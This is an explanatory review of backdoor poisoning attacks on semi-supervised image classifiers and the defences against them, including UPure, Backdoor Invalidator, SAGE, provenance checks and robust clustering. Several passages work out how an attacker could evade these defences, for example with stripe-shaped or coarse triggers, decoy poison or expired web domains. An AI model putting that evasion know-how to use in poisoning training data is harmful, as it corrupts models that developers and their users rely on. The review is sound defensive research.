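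Anti-backdoor learning failed because strong alterations keep the loss on poisoned images about as high as the loss on clean ones. Strip caught more than 90% of triggered images for FixMatch on SVHN, where the backdoor almost always worked. Strip failed in the other three settings, where the backdoor was slightly less reliable. An attacker could therefore evade Strip by accepting a slightly less reliable backdoor.

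Studies disagree about how well fine-tuning works. Lee, Kao and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning*, found that it cut the grid's success against FixMatch on CIFAR-10 from 97.5% to 3.6%, with almost no loss of accuracy. They fine-tuned on "5% of the labeled data", which could mean 2,500 images, far more than the 100 labels used for training. But *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* had 4,000 labels on the same dataset and still measured an attack success rate of 86.5% after fine-tuning, so the amount of clean data probably doesn't explain the difference. Fine-tuning takes little enough compute to be worth trying, but a developer shouldn't count on it.

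### Adding noise to fine detail

Lee and colleagues' own defence, Unlabeled Data Purification (UPure), changes the unlabelled images before training. It assumes that a trigger which survives strong alterations must be a fine, repeating pattern. For each image, the program

1. computes the discrete cosine transform, which describes the image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to pixel-by-pixel detail
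2. adds random noise to the finest patterns
3. turns the result back into an image and blanks out a square of it.

To decide how much to disturb, Lee and colleagues use the trade-off between rate, distortion and perception:

R(D, P) = min I(X, X̂), subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D and d(p_X, p_X̂) ≤ P

X is the original image and X̂ is the purified one. The rate I is how much information about the original survives purification. The distortion Δ measures how much the two images differ, and d measures how much purified images as a group differ from real ones. A low rate should remove more of the trigger, while low values of Δ and d keep the images useful for training.

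Lee and colleagues compared the noise with two alternatives, using FixMatch on CIFAR-10. Attack success is the share of test images containing the trigger that the model assigns to the target class.

| Treatment of fine detail | Distortion | Perceptual difference | Lowest possible rate | Accuracy | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set to zero | 8.69 | 13.35 | 1.76 | 90.52% | 0.72% |
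| Replace with detail from a labelled image | 13.84 | 24.73 | 1.43 | 88.86% | 0.00% |
| Add noise | 0.77 | almost 0 | 3.51 | 91.05% | 0.00% |

The theory fits the accuracy figures better than the attack figures. Noise needs the highest rate, so it should let through the most information about the trigger, yet no attack succeeded. The reported image quality, a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 45.43 decibels, corresponds to a typical change of only about 1.4 brightness steps per pixel value, while the grid in Lee and colleagues' illustrations is 30 steps bright. Their proof doesn't resolve this, because it assumes that a trigger fails once enough wave patterns have changed, regardless of how much each one changes. An independent replication would be valuable.

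#### Results and gaps

UPure reduced the grid's success to 0% in every test with UDA, FixMatch and FlexMatch. On CIFAR-10, accuracy for these methods fell by less than two points. Other methods fared worse:

- For ReMixMatch on CIFAR-10, 29.6% of triggered images still ended in the target class.
- For ReMixMatch on CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 72.6% to 61.8%.
- For MixMatch on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 87.6%.

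The drop in attack success rate "from 99.78% to 0%" reported in the abstract comes from a single setting, FlexMatch on STL-10. Lee and colleagues also tested a nearly invisible repeating trigger, whose success rate fell from 91.2% to 0%. DePuD, an older purification method, tries to locate a suspicious region in each image. It left the grid trigger's success rate at 94.6% for FixMatch on CIFAR-10, perhaps because a grid covers the whole image.

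Lee and colleagues tested UPure only against repeating triggers, and not against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker might use vertical stripes. In a 32-by-32 image, UPure adds noise only to wave patterns that are fine both horizontally and vertically. Vertical stripes don't vary from top to bottom, so the noise wouldn't affect them however narrow they are. Nobody seems to have tried this, and the stripes would still have to work as a trigger after FixMatch altered the image.

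### Blurring, excluding and mixing

*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (*IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security*, 2026) presents a defence called Backdoor Invalidator, which combines three measures.

The first is a Gaussian blur of all training images, which averages neighbouring pixels and so weakens fine patterns. The second, complementary learning, replaces FixMatch's usual training on guessed labels in the early stage. Instead of learning that an image is a horse, the network learns which classes it does not belong to. The program marks class *j* as excluded with probability

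(1 − g_j(x)) · σ

where g_j(x) is the network's probability for class *j*, and σ is the share of unlabelled images whose weakly and strongly altered copies get the same guess. Suppose the network gives an image a 70% probability of "horse" and 20% of "deer", and σ is 0.5. The program then excludes "horse" with a probability of 15% and "deer" with 40%. The idea is that a network can easily tie a trigger to one class but has more trouble using it to rule out all the others.

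The third measure mixes unlabelled images with labelled ones in the later stage of training:

x̃ = λ′ · x_labelled + (1 − λ′) · x_unlabelled

The labels mix too, as in MixMatch, and λ′ is at least 0.5. If a horse with a grid makes up 30% of a mixture with a labelled truck, the network trains on an image with a faint grid and the label "70% truck, 30% horse". Over many mixtures, the grid appears with every class and predicts none of them well. Backdoors fail for the same reason when their poisoned images get many different guessed labels.

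The next table shows how much each measure contributes against the grid. The first figure is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class, and the figure in brackets is ordinary accuracy.

| Added to FixMatch | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 93.8% (94.2%) | 91.8% (71.1%) |
| Blur | 8.9% (92.6%) | 11.2% (59.4%) |
| Complementary learning | 1.2% (86.4%) | 0.2% (53.1%) |
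| Mixing | 26.7% (93.9%) | 53.8% (70.4%) |
| Blur and mixing | 5.7% (93.1%) | 12.4% (65.9%) |
| All three | 2.5% (93.4%) | 3.2% (65.4%) |

Complementary learning blocks the backdoor almost completely on its own but costs a lot of accuracy, most of which mixing restores.

#### What the average covers

Backdoor Invalidator cut average attack success from 84.7% to 1.8%, according to the abstract. This figure appears to describe the two strong attacks, the grid and a less visible frequency-based trigger, rather than all five attacks tested. The other three, including DeHiB, rarely worked even without a defence. For FixMatch and FlexMatch on four datasets, the average success rate over all five attacks is about 38% before the defence. The average over the two strong attacks falls from 84.3% to 1.6% with the defence.

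The abstract also states that the defence doesn't sacrifice accuracy on clean data, but the results contradict this. For FixMatch under the grid attack, accuracy stayed within a point on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 but fell from 71.1% to 65.4% on CIFAR-100. The main CIFAR-10 test also used 4,000 labels. The loss was largest with only 40 labels, where accuracy was 78.1%, compared with 86% to 89% in the original FixMatch experiments.

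The protection weakens as the attacker poisons more images. When the attacker put the grid on every image of the target class in CIFAR-100, which is 1% of the dataset, the model assigned 21.3% of triggered test images to that class. On CIFAR-10, the figure was 7.6% when the attacker poisoned half the target class.

The main tests don't include an attacker who adapts to the defence. A coarser trigger is an obvious candidate. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of γ pixels reduces the contrast of stripes that repeat every *p* pixels to a fraction of

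exp(−2π²γ² / p²)

Backdoor Invalidator blurs images with γ = 1. At that setting, stripes that repeat every two pixels, like the lines of the grid, keep 0.7% of their contrast, but stripes that repeat every eight pixels keep 73%. A trigger made of the wider stripes would get past the blur, though the other two measures don't depend on the trigger having fine detail and might still stop it. The trigger might also fail without any defence, as several smooth patterns did in Shejwalkar and colleagues' tests.

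Blurring and UPure's faint noise should do little against Carlini's path of blended images. Blurring a blend gives the same result as blending two blurred photographs, so the blurred images still form a path from source to target. A developer defending against both attacks would need to combine these measures with something like Carlini's monitoring, and no published test seems to cover that combination.

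*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* also reports that starting from a network pretrained on clean ImageNet photographs greatly reduced the grid's success, especially in the first 100,000 training steps. A network that already recognises horses can rely less on the grid. Many developers start from pretrained networks anyway, so this protection may require no extra work, as long as nobody has poisoned the pretraining data.

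*SemPurify* (2026) extends purification by using an image tagging model to identify what an image shows, then using that information to guide the restoration of the image without the trigger. It needs neither clean samples nor access to the classifier, which would suit unlabelled data. But it assumes that the poison is separate from the image's content, which is not true when an attacker adds a series of generated images that gradually turn from a frog into a ship, because the content itself is the poison.

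### Having people check a few examples

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that developers should stop training on data nobody has inspected. Carlini suggests having a person quickly check the images that a program flags.

That works for double exposures but probably not for subtle changes. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks. The annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned images with correct labels and slight pixel changes.

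The same study found that defences that compare the data with a reference set assumed to be clean fail even when less than 1% of that set is poisoned. One detector did worse than chance with a single poisoned image among 100. A developer who draws 100 images at random from data with a poisoning rate of 0.2% has an 18% chance of including at least one poisoned image.

Han and colleagues therefore use both clean and poisoned examples that experts have verified. Their method, SAGE, scores each remaining image x by its similarity to the verified ones:

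score(x) = Σ exp(τ · s(x, x_j)) g_j / Σ exp(τ · s(x, x_j))

Here g_j is 1 if experts judged example *j* poisoned and 0 if they judged it clean, s is the similarity between two images' features, and τ controls how strongly the nearest examples dominate. A network trained on a separate dataset supplies the features, so the attacker's images can't distort them.

On CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test of attacks without triggers. Those attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time, and the developer lost less than 2% of the training data. SAGE also suppressed backdoor attacks without discarding too much data.

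These tests used labelled training data, but SAGE doesn't rely on the labels of the images it checks. In semi-supervised learning, the labelled examples could serve as the verified clean ones. Finding the first poisoned examples is harder. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, a reviewer who misses 86% of poisoned images would have to check about 3,600 random images to recognise one. A filter such as Carlini's could select better images to check. An attacker might respond by planting two kinds of poison, one crude enough for reviewers to find and another that looks nothing like it.

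### Knowing where the data came from

Defenders can use records of where data came from without assuming anything about what poison looks like. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) separates passive defences, which repair the damage after an attack, from active ones, which prevent it. Checking sources is an active defence.

Large web datasets often store links instead of images, so whoever controls a linked address controls the image. Han and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million images, by buying expired web domains. This is a tenth of the lowest poisoning rate in Carlini's main experiments. But it amounts to 40,000 images, and Carlini's path on CIFAR-10 used 50 images.

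A developer can detect replaced images by storing a fingerprint of each file when the dataset is compiled, but this doesn't help if an image was malicious from the start. Limiting the number of images from each account or domain would help more against a path of blends. With a limit of five, an attacker would need ten accounts to place 50 blends, which is a modest obstacle because accounts are easy to obtain. A shared origin could also confirm a suspicion. If 50 images influence one another unusually strongly and all come from three new accounts, a developer has good reason to remove them.

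### Making clusters harder to join

If the data don't form long, curved clusters, a developer can also choose a clustering rule that resists bridges, such as Ward's method.

Another option is to repeat the clustering on random halves of the unlabelled data and keep only the connections that appear in most runs. A bridge of ten points that breaks if any one is missing survives in about one run in a thousand (0.5¹⁰), while a dense natural connection usually survives. But an attacker who knows this can put five points at every step, which gives each step a 97% chance of surviving and the whole bridge a 73% chance. The attacker then needs 50 points instead of 10, but the defence also removes any natural connections as thin as the original bridge.

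Clustering can also help filter out poisoned data. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) learns features of speech recordings without using their labels, then clusters the recordings to find the poisoned ones. The attacks it addresses rely on wrong labels, which can't affect features learned without labels. This advantage may disappear when the attacker poisons the unlabelled recordings or images. Zhou and colleagues planted a trigger in this kind of label-free clustering, and they cite earlier attacks that planted backdoors in image encoders through a small share of the unlabelled data. They also mention PatchSearch, a defence that looks for poisoned images in such data and removes them, but it targets patch-shaped triggers. A developer who uses clusters to find poison should therefore learn the features from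 a separate, trusted dataset, as Han and colleagues do.
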